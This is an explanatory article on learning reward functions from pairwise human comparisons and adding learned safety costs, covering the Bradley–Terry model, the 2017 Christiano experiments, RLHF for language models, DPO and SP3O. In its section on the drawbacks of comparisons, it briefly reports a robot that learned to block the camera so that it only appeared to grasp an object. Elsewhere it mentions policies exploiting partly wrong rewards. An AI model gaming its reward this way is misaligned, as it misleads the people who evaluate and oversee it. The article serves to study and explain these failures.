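# Learning reward functions from pairwise human preferences, and adding learned safety costs

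## Why learn goals from comparisons, and what a safety cost adds

Preference-based reward learning trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. People look at two examples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one. A statistical model fitted to hundreds or thousands of these choices can then score new behaviour on its own, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well. Researchers developed the method on robots and video games. It is now best known for its use in the language models behind chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later refinement adds a second function, a safety cost, which measures harm separately, and training has to keep this cost below a limit.

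### Trial and error, and where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the system receives an observation and responds with an action. For a simulated robot, the observation is a list of numbers (height, joint angles, speeds) and the action is a set of motor commands. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. In current systems it is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters. After each action the system also receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely.

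A video game provides a reward in the form of points, but most other tasks have no built-in score, so someone has to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the person who set the task.

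The standard illustration is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Anyone can tell a backflip from a stumble, but it is hard to describe one in terms of joint speeds. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers at the company spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. They multiplied the robot's backward roll by one plus three small bonuses: 0.3 times its height, 0.1 times a term for motor commands that went along with the motion of the joints, and 0.05 times its backward slide. This worked, but the flip was "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from human comparisons. For that one, a person looked at about 900 pairs of short clips and chose the clip in each pair that came closer to a backflip, which took less than an hour in total.

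The comparison of two hours with one is anecdotal, because it covers a single behaviour and the researchers gave the feedback and judged the elegance themselves. It matters more that the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience during that hour of human time, which is more than anyone could have rated. The researchers used the 900 answers to fit a reward model, a function that gives higher scores to behaviour people prefer, and this model then supplied the reward at every step.

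Each clip showed a segment, which is a sequence of observations and actions covering one or two seconds of behaviour. The person choosing between segments is the annotator. The annotator's goal can even conflict with the one built into the environment. For example, the racing game Enduro awards points for overtaking, but *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a policy that learned from comparisons to drive level with the other cars.

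### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

The most direct way to convey a task is to perform it. Given a demonstration, an algorithm can train the policy to copy what the demonstrator did in each situation (imitation learning), or it can infer a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's actions (inverse reinforcement learning). A demonstration is informative because it contains a good action for every step, but it requires somebody who can do the task. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that some tasks are too hard for people to do well and that good demonstrations are expensive to collect. Some robots, such as the one-legged Hopper, also have no human counterpart, which makes their movements hard to demonstrate. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, consider the even harder case of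 swarm robots whose target behaviour exists only at the level of the whole swarm. An expert can neither show what one of these robots should do nor write down its reward, but can still say which of two attempts went better.

Numerical scores require less of the person, who only has to judge. In TAMER, a framework from 2009, a trainer watches the system at work and gives its actions negative, neutral or positive marks. Zhang and colleagues report that a later version with a deep network outperformed the people who had trained it, so the trainer's skill need not limit the result. But it is hard to know what a mark means. COACH, a rival method, is based on the assumption that trainers mark actions relative to what the system currently does. They praise an improvement at first and stop once it has become routine. If so, the same action earns +1 early in training and 0 later, and an algorithm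 that treats the marks as a fixed reward will misread them. In the COACH paper's experiments with artificial feedback, whether each method converged depended critically on whether the feedback had the meaning that the method assumed.

A comparison shows the annotator both items at once, so the annotator doesn't need a fixed scale. Christiano and colleagues say from experience that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they give no measurements of this. They did measure how well a reward model learns from comparisons and from scores when a program that knows the true reward replaces the human. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the size of the reward varies widely there, which makes exact scores hard to predict. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

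Comparisons have drawbacks too. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so learning a task takes hundreds or thousands of choices. Annotators can also judge only what they see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

The idea was already some years old. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, published in 2011, Akrour's group had a robot perform a candidate behaviour, an expert rank it against earlier ones, and an algorithm build new candidates from an estimate of the expert's preferences. *APRIL*, published in 2012, added a rule for choosing which candidate to show next, and needed only about two dozen rankings on each of two small simulated problems, getting a car up a hill and planning a course of cancer treatment. *A Bayesian Approach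 for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used short snippets of behaviour instead of long runs, and tested the method with a program standing in for the expert. It also appeared in 2012, as did work by Johannes Fürnkranz and co-workers that modelled the preferences directly. Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the basic approach of Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to scale it up with deep networks, where the earlier work had used simple reward functions over a few hand-coded features.

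### From choices to scores

The step from a pile of choices to a reward function rests on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every item a score s. The Bradley–Terry model then assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each item has a probability of 0.5 of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives it 0.88. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. For a clip, the score is the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to each step.

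Nobody observes the scores, only the choices. Fitting therefore means looking for the reward function under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = − Σ log P(chosen item preferred to rejected item),

with the sum running over all comparisons. A tie counts as half a choice in each direction. The table gives the loss from one comparison, depending on whether the annotator sided with the model.

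| Difference in score | Probability that the higher-scored item wins | Loss if the annotator picks it | Loss if the annotator picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total reward of 5 and clip B a total of 3. If the annotator picks A, the loss is small and the model hardly changes. If the annotator picks B, the fitting step lowers A's total and raises B's. The strength of the push on the difference between the totals is one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, so it is 0.12 if the annotator picks A and 0.88 if the annotator picks B. Answers the model considered unlikely therefore change the model most, including those where the annotator pressed the wrong key.

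### Human comparisons in the training of language models

For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and the policy assigns a probability to each possible response. A whole response takes the place of the segment and usually receives a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human judgements on the answers of 21 language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. In the usual pipeline, the model first learns to follow instructions by imitating demonstrations, which are responses that people have written. It then learns from comparisons, because picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, particularly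 when judging tone or harmlessness.

By 2026, human comparisons are one of three main sources of reward. The second is AI feedback, where a language model picks the better response instead of a human annotator, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method. Liu and colleagues cite results in which such labels match human ones on summarisation and dialogue at far lower cost. They also warn that the AI judge's biases pass into training, and say that many systems therefore keep some human supervision as an anchor. The third source is a reward that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained on signals of this kind. No program can check for tact or general helpfulness, so Liu and colleagues regard checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback. They give no figures for how the leading laboratories divide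 training among the three sources, so it is hard to judge from their account how much any particular commercial model relies on human comparisons.

### A separate cost for safety

A single reward has to represent everything a person wants, including goals that conflict. For example, the owner of a delivery robot may want parcels to arrive quickly and nobody to get hurt. The obvious reward is the number of deliveries minus a penalty w for each collision. Suppose a careful driving style manages 8 deliveries and 0.01 collisions an hour, and a hurried style manages 12 deliveries and 0.2 collisions (the figures are invented). The hurried style scores higher with w = 10 (10.0 to 7.9), but the careful style scores higher with w = 30 (7.7 to 6.0). The ranking switches at a penalty of about 21, which the owner has no way of knowing beforehand. If better wheels let the hurried style manage 20 deliveries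 an hour with as many collisions as before, this threshold rises, and the hurried style scores higher again at w = 30 (14.0 to 7.7).

The alternative is to leave speed as the reward, make collisions a separate cost, and state a limit on the cost. This is the constrained problem:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d.

E stands for the average over everything the policy does, and d is the threshold. Setting d = 0.05 collisions an hour rules out the hurried style, whichever wheels are used. The owner still has to choose a number, but can discuss "at most one collision in twenty hours" with an insurer, unlike an exchange rate between parcels and bruises.

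A bumper switch can count collisions, but no sensor detects that a pedestrian had to jump aside or that a chatbot's advice on medication would injure whoever followed it, so the cost must also come from human judgement. One early step was a 2018 method in which a person watched a system train and blocked catastrophic actions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the blocked actions could then be used to train a classifier that recognises and stops unsafe ones. A cost model goes further than a yes-or-no filter by assigning each segment or response a number that rises with the harm.

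Comparisons alone cannot determine where "unsafe" begins on the cost scale. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change its predictions. This hardly matters for a reward, because a higher score still means a better response, but a limit needs a fixed reference point. Annotators therefore also label individual responses as safe or unsafe, and these labels let the fit place zero at the border between the two.

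Even with the border in place, the constraint applies to the average cost. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero although one response in ten is badly harmful. Liu and colleagues raise a related concern about preference training in general, that average improvement may be too weak a standard where safety is critical. They cite 2025 work by Chittepu and others on a stronger standard, a guarantee with a stated probability that harmful responses stay below a target threshold.

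## Fitting a reward to comparisons, step by step

The Bradley–Terry loss fits a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons. During training, however, an improving policy keeps producing behaviour that nobody has compared yet. Christiano and colleagues therefore ran three processes in parallel: collecting behaviour from the policy, asking people to compare it, and fitting the reward model to their comparisons. Language model training still uses most parts of this procedure, mainly in a different order.

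### Acting, judging and fitting

The policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning on the rewards that the reward model predicts. Because the reward model keeps changing, an action that scored well early in training may score badly later. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy-gradient algorithms, which shift the policy's action probabilities a little at a time and had already worked in other projects with changing rewards. They used TRPO for the robots and A2C for the Atari games, both with settings close to the usual ones.

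A program cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to an annotator to judge. The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. The annotator could press a key for the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Ties stay in the data because they indicate that the two clips deserve about the same total reward. The program drops pairs marked "can't tell" because that answer gives no information about the reward.

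Annotators received written instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only events visible in the clip. For Hopper, the first criterion was movement to the right, and the second, for near-ties, was height. Annotators had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it, since a short clip of an unfamiliar game is hard to interpret.

Fitting adjusts the reward model to all the answers collected so far. For the games, it uses only the latest 3,000, so that new labels keep enough weight. The updated reward model then goes back to the acting process. None of the three processes waits for the others, so the policy can keep practising while the annotator is away.

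The reward model is an ensemble of three neural networks, or predictors. Each trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. Christiano and colleagues also held back about 37% of the data for each predictor. If the loss on the held-back comparisons rises too far above the training loss, the predictor is fitting its training data too closely, and the program raises a penalty on large network weights. It aims to keep the held-back loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

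Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the three predictors can settle on different levels. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised each predictor's output before averaging. They also gave the combined reward a mean of zero and a constant spread, so that its scale would not drift during learning.

### One update by hand

Suppose the rewards for the steps of clip A add up to 1.2 and those for clip B to 0.2. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is

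P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.2 − 0.2))) = 0.731.

If the annotator picks A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. The slope of the loss is −(1 − 0.731) = −0.269 with respect to A's total and +0.269 with respect to B's. Fitting moves the totals against the slope, so A's rises and B's falls. If the totals could move freely with a step size of 0.1, they would become 1.227 and 0.173, which would raise P to 0.742 and lower the loss to 0.299.

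The other answers push the totals differently:

| Annotator's answer | Loss | Push on A's total | Push on B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.313 | +0.269 | −0.269 |
| B | 1.313 | −0.731 | +0.731 |
| Tie | 0.813 | −0.231 | +0.231 |
| Can't tell | none | none | none |

A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. Because the model had scored A one point above B, a tie lowers A's score and raises B's.

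A clip's total is the sum of its steps' rewards, so every step in the clip receives the same push, and it takes many comparisons to learn which steps matter. If a clean landing appears often in chosen clips and rarely in rejected ones, the pushes on its reward add up, while the pushes on steps common to both kinds of clip largely cancel out. The predictor is a network that uses the same parameters for all inputs, so raising the reward for one landing also raises it for similar landings in clips no annotator saw, which is why a few hundred answers can supply a reward for millions of steps.

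The plain formula has a weakness when the gap between two clips is large. With totals of 8 and 0, it predicts the better clip with a probability of 0.9997. Should the annotator's finger slip, the loss is 8.0 and the push on the totals is almost at its maximum of 1. But people slip at some constant rate, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are coin tosses:

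P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5.

For the totals of 1.2 and 0.2, the probability drops from 0.731 to 0.708. Whatever the totals, it stays between 0.05 and 0.95. A mistaken answer on the pair with totals of 8 and 0 now gives a loss of 3.0 instead of 8.0, and the push shrinks from nearly 1 to 0.006, because the model allows for random answers. The 10% was assumed, not measured from how often these annotators erred.

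### Choosing the pairs and spreading the labels

An hour of training produces far more clips than anyone can compare. To choose which pairs to show the annotator, Christiano and colleagues drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used each of the three predictors to forecast the annotator's answer, and kept the pairs on which the forecasts varied most. If the predictors put the probability that A wins at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer will show that at least one of them is badly off. If all three put it at 0.5, the clips are probably about equally good, and the predictors would learn little from an answer.

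The timing of the comparisons also matters. Early labels give the policy a usable reward from the start, but they show only the behaviour of an untrained policy. Waiting lets the labels cover the behaviour that matters, but by then a poor reward may have taught the policy the wrong things. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from a randomly initialised policy before training began. The labelling rate then declined, halving by the time the policy had taken 2 million steps. For the games, the reward model trained on an initial 500 comparisons before the policy started to learn.

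### Results on robots and Atari games

To test whether comparisons can replace a reward, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had one and hid it. They covered the score on the Atari screens with a black patch. They also removed the signal that a game or an attempt had ended, since an early end reveals that something went wrong. They used the true reward to measure the results. Besides human annotators, they used a simulated one, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

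On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 labels came close to ordinary training on the true reward, although progress was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward a little later. Human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. Annotators had instructions to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the original reward's hand-written bonus for staying upright.

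The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels each. Results with a simulated annotator show how well the method itself could perform. With 3,300 simulated labels, it matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong. It approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it improved substantially but never matched ordinary training. Its Breakout score reached 20, or 50 with enough labels.

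On most games, people did about as well as the simulated annotator or slightly worse, often matching a simulated annotator that gave 40% fewer labels. On Qbert, the policy trained by people did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, people did better than the simulated annotator. A policy exploring at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so ordinary training with the same algorithm gets little reward to learn from. Human annotators rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy they trained did better than ordinary training.

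Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, while the simulated curves average three or five runs, so a lucky or unlucky annotator could account for some of the differences. One of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight robotics tasks. The annotators also received short, clear written criteria for the benchmark tasks. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal someone has already put into words, which is easier than conveying a goal nobody has stated.

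New behaviours, such as Hopper's backflip, come closer to the harder case. The backflip took 900 comparisons, and another robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to run forward on one leg with 800. The Enduro policy that kept level with the other cars needed about 1,300, and changes in the background still disrupted it. The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves, and the only evidence of success is video.

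Annotators took three to five seconds to compare an average pair of clips. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little. That holds for clips that a person can judge at a glance, but a pair of long written answers takes much longer to read, and an expert who can check them is paid more than the minimum wage.

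### Removing one part at a time

To find out which design choices mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one by one and trained again with simulated labels. Performance was clearly worse when they collected all the labels at the start. In Pong, some policies trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. An untrained player constantly misses the ball and rarely scores, so early clips give the reward model much better evidence about losing points than about winning them. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the labels never covered, where it maximises a reward that is only partly right. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

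Comparing clips also worked better than comparing single frames, at least on the robotics tasks, where Christiano and colleagues tested this. Single frames would have needed many more comparisons to match the results. A longer clip provides more information in total but less per frame. The researchers chose the clip length based on how long annotators took to judge each comparison. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clip past that point.

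This reasoning depends on the task. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, trained simulated robot hands to move in a more human-like way and had annotators compare whole attempts. Throwing an object or opening a bottle took at most 600 steps, and a fragment would have been harder to judge than the whole movement. Five annotators gave 1,000 comparisons per round, at 10 to 20 seconds each. The program then cut every attempt into overlapping windows of about a third of a second and gave each window the label of the whole attempt. This turned 1,000 comparisons into more than 100,000 training examples, but many of them must be wrong, because a clumsy throw also contains moments of natural movement.

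Choosing queries by disagreement did worse than picking pairs at random on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation. They suggested choosing pairs by the expected value of the information in the answer, but left this to later work.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared the two rules on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 simulated labels per task and five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Its information rule takes the uncertainty about the annotator's answer and subtracts the part that would remain even if the true reward were known. If three predictors give A probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in one pair and 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 in another, the two pairs have the same variance. But the expected information is about 0.08 bits for the first pair and 0.11 for the second,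 because an answer of "B" to the second would almost rule out the predictor that gave 0.95. In the experiments, only the information rule did at least as well as random choice with all five ways of estimating uncertainty. So the problem seems to lie at least partly in the disagreement rule and not only in the small ensemble of 2017, although nobody has shown that the same ranking holds with human annotators on these tasks.

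### From clips to written responses

With a language model, a whole response takes the place of a clip, and both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt. This avoids a difficulty with robot clips, which usually begin in different positions, so one may look better merely because the robot was already upright at the start.

The reward model usually begins as a copy of the language model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) remove the last layer, which turns the network's internal summary of a text into probabilities for the next word, and add a small part that turns the summary into a single number. The loss stays the same.

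The order of work differs more, because the usual pipeline runs the three processes one after another. The starting model, already trained on demonstrations, writes pairs of responses, and annotators compare them. The reward model is then fitted once to this fixed dataset, and the policy is trained against the reward model. This is easier to organise than keeping annotators on call throughout training, but it resembles the arrangement that produced the endless Pong rallies, because the comparisons cover only the kind of text the starting model writes.

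Much of the protection comes from the KL penalty. During training, each response y to a prompt x earns

r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) the probability that the current policy gives to the response, π₀(y | x) the probability under the fixed starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

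In an invented example with β = 0.1, one response scores 2.0 and has become 20 times as likely as it was under the starting model. Its penalty is 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.3, which leaves 1.7. Another response scores 3.0 but has become about 500 million times as likely, which is possible for a long text because its probability is a product of hundreds of small factors. Its penalty is 2.0, which leaves 1.0. The penalty thus favours the first response. The rationale is that a high score is less trustworthy for text the starting model would almost never write. The penalty limits overoptimisation but does not eliminate it. The robots of 2017 did not need such a penalty because their policies began with random parameters, so there was no reason to keep them close to their starting point.

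The alternative is to keep collecting comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual argument, that labels on newly generated responses make up for the limited coverage and quality of a fixed dataset. Asghari and colleagues measured how much this can save, using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters as the policy. In the fixed-dataset version, the starting model wrote all the pairs. In the online version, the algorithm updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts, so the next pairs came from the improved policy.

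In the online version, if the reward model gives response A a 0.731 chance of beating B, the policy update uses a signal of 0.731 − 0.5 = +0.231 for A, which makes A more likely, and −0.231 for B, which makes B less likely. Asghari and colleagues found that this online training improved for a while and then collapsed, and that adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse. They also kept a KL term, but it pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent parameters, so the policy can move further from its starting point than under the usual penalty.

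The complete algorithm also chooses responses using an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched what the fixed-dataset version achieved with 200,000. This reduction in comparisons comes from the whole algorithm, not from fresh labels alone. A larger reward model, fitted to real human choices, simulated the annotator and also judged the final policies, so a policy that learned that model's quirks would look better than it is. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates beyond anything they trained.

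Choosing queries by uncertainty has had mixed results for language models, as it had for robots. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one selection rule on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rule picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. With AI judges as annotators, it gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. It helped with Gemma-2B, a weak model whose general abilities sometimes collapsed under random selection. Oh and colleagues suspect that a capable policy already produces varied and relevant responses, so a random pair is informative enough.

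*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) got better results by using disagreement to decide which prompts need an annotator. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes scatter, the annotator compares two of the responses. If they agree, the ensemble supplies the label itself. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the annotator's, because otherwise it would be learning from its own guesses. For the same number of annotator labels, AERO's policies won more often than those of three other methods, though the lead over the strongest of them was small. The experiments used models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a reward model again replaced human annotators. The gain also doesn't show that uncertain prompts make better queries, since AERO's policies also trained on many labels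 from the ensemble.

### Segment preferences without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model, so there is no reward network to train or for the policy to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the policy's own probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula. It replaces each response's score with β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), the same expression as in the KL penalty. Minimising the loss then makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model. But DPO assumes that both items start from the same situation and that chance plays no part in what follows an action, which suits responses to one prompt but not a robot on uneven ground.

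Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, drop both assumptions and return to short segments. In each round, the current policy produces several complete runs, and the program cuts them into segments and pairs these at random. Several annotators then judge each pair. Suppose 37 out of 50 prefer segment A. Reading the Bradley–Terry formula backwards gives the difference in value between the two segments:

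D = ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05.

The policy update uses D directly, making the actions in A more likely in proportion to D. The same update with the pair reversed makes the actions in B less likely. The judgements apply only near the policy that produced the segments, so a limit on how much any action's probability can change keeps the updated policy close to it. The updated policy then produces new runs, and the cycle repeats.

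Christiano and colleagues (2017) told annotators to judge only what they saw in the clips, whereas Assmus and colleagues assume in SP3O that annotators also consider how well things are likely to go from a segment's last step onwards. Most people would prefer a clip of a robot walking towards its goal to one of a robot walking away from it, even if both robots were equally far from the goal on average during the clip, but a sum of rewards based on distance would score the two clips the same.

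Under this assumption, Assmus and colleagues prove that comparing segments pushes the policy in the same direction as comparing entire runs would, provided the segments come from the current policy. They also derive a limit on the error in estimating the policy's value:

error ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν.

Here L is the length of a segment, N is the total number of steps the annotators watch, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The symbol ν is the largest mistake an annotator makes about what happens after the segment, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. Longer segments leave annotators less to guess, which shrinks the second term, but the same viewing time then yields fewer segments, which increases the first. With γ = 0.99, lengthening segments from 5 steps to 50 cuts the second term by 36% and roughly triples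 the first. In a test on Half-Cheetah, the best length increased with the viewing budget, as the formula predicts.

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that have no reward model on Ant, Half-Cheetah and a swimming robot, averaging 100 runs per setting. At the longest time horizon, SP3O outperformed the other methods on all three robots with at least one of three segment lengths, and some of the other methods got worse as runs became longer. For language, they trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model released in 2021, to continue prompts that invite toxic text without producing toxic text. The segments were single sentences, and a toxicity classifier picked the better one. For the same KL divergence from the starting model, SP3O produced less toxic text than an online version of DPO and did about as well as P3O, the older method it builds on. When the continuations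 grew from 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), SP3O learned faster, while online DPO and P3O learned more slowly.

The robot comparison favors SP3O in two ways. First, the simulated annotator's estimate of what follows a segment came from what actually happened in the recorded run, which no human annotator could know. Second, the methods had equal viewing time rather than an equal number of answers. At 1,000 steps per run, the time for 45 comparisons of complete runs is enough for 900 comparisons of 50-step segments. This is fair if people judge short clips proportionally faster, but the annotators in 2017 needed a while to understand each clip, however short.

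The larger obstacle is the number of labels. Those 900 comparisons, each answered 50 times in each of 100 updates, come to 4.5 million simulated answers for one robot. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human answers. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs queries throughout training and recommend it only where feedback is easy to obtain, for example from a rule or an AI judge. They did not compare SP3O with a method that has a reward model. Asghari and colleagues did test versions of their language-model training without a reward model. The best of these did somewhat better than the fixed-dataset method but much worse than their online algorithm with a reward model.

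## What comparisons leave undetermined

Many different reward functions predict the same annotator choices, and some of them lead to very different behaviour. More labels and better-chosen pairs help a reward model predict those choices more accurately, but even unlimited comparisons and a perfect fit may not be enough to choose between these functions.

### The zero point

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two clips' scores, so adding a constant c to the reward for every step does not change the prediction when the clips are the same length.

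Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not affect comparisons between equally long clips, but it can change which behavior earns the most when the policy can choose how long an attempt lasts, as it often can. Suppose a robot that finishes its task in 10 steps earns a total of 5, while one that wanders around for 100 steps earns 0. Adding 0.1 per step raises the totals to 6 and 10, so wandering becomes the better plan. Any constant above about 0.056 has this effect.

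*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid in which a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route, but if the reward per step shifts to +1, the best policy avoids the goal forever. In the paper's experiments on grids of this kind, the standard method performed extremely badly without a correction, with both simulated and human preferences.

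If every attempt lasts 1,000 steps, adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds 1,000c to every attempt's total and doesn't change the ranking. Attempts in the 2017 experiments had a fixed length because Christiano and colleagues removed early endings, which can give away information about the task. For the robots, they replaced the rule that ended an attempt after a fall with a penalty that the policy had to learn. When attempts can end early, the undetermined constant can itself guide the policy. If the learned reward is positive on average, a fall that ends the attempt loses later reward, so the policy learns to stay upright even if no annotator has ever judged a fall. If the learned reward is negative on average, the policy learns to fall as soon as possible. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem partly explains why fixed-length tasks became common. Normalising the learned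 rewards to a mean of zero, as in 2017, sets the constant by treating an average step as exactly as good as having finished, which may not be true.

Another remedy is to keep the endings and include them in the comparisons. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) extends a finished attempt with extra steps that earn exactly 0. A clip may then contain 4 steps of walking followed by 6 of these extra steps. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every real step raises this clip's total by 0.4, but raises the total for a clip with 10 steps of walking by 1.0. The difference between the two totals changes, so the comparisons now contain evidence about the constant.

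For a language model, the constant is harmless, and it can even differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper behind DPO, proves that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the KL penalty. The formula for that best policy, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give in their survey, shows why:

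π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies each numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels out. If two responses start out equally likely and β is 1, scores of 1 and 0 give the first response a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 101 and 100.

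The undetermined constant in each prompt's scores does not matter when the policy cannot choose its prompts and gives exactly one response to each. If a developer added up the scores over a whole conversation, the constant would matter, and a positive one would reward the policy for keeping the user talking. The constant also makes scores for different prompts incomparable, so a safety cost with one limit for all prompts needs a zero point from a source other than comparisons.

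### The scale

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores depends on how consistently people choose. It is 1.0 if 73% of annotators prefer one response, and 4.6 if 99% do.

How consistently annotators prefer one answer to another doesn't show how much the difference matters. Suppose 99 out of 100 annotators prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one. In another pair, one answer gives the right dose of a medicine and the other a dangerous dose, but the error is hard to spot, so only 73 out of 100 prefer the right dose. In the learned reward, the typo then counts for more than four times as much as the dose. A policy that had to choose between the two errors would accept the wrong dose to avoid the typo.

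Perfectly consistent annotators would make the problem worse, because their comparisons would show only the order of the outcomes and not the distances between them. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins a prize the other half. An annotator who never makes a mistake prefers the winning clip to the safe one and the safe one to the losing one, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Information about the distances comes entirely from how often people contradict the order.

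The learned reward differences therefore also depend on what the developer assumes about annotators' mistakes. If 90% of annotators choose clip A, the plain formula gives a difference of 2.2. With the 2017 assumption that a tenth of all answers are coin tosses, the same 90% gives 2.8.

The overall scale matters less than the relative sizes of the gaps. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy earns the most reward. In the formula for the best language model policy, the reward appears only as r / β, so doubling all scores has the same effect as halving β. Tuning β can therefore correct a wrong overall scale, but it can't make the dose count for more than the typo.

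### Measuring the strength of a preference

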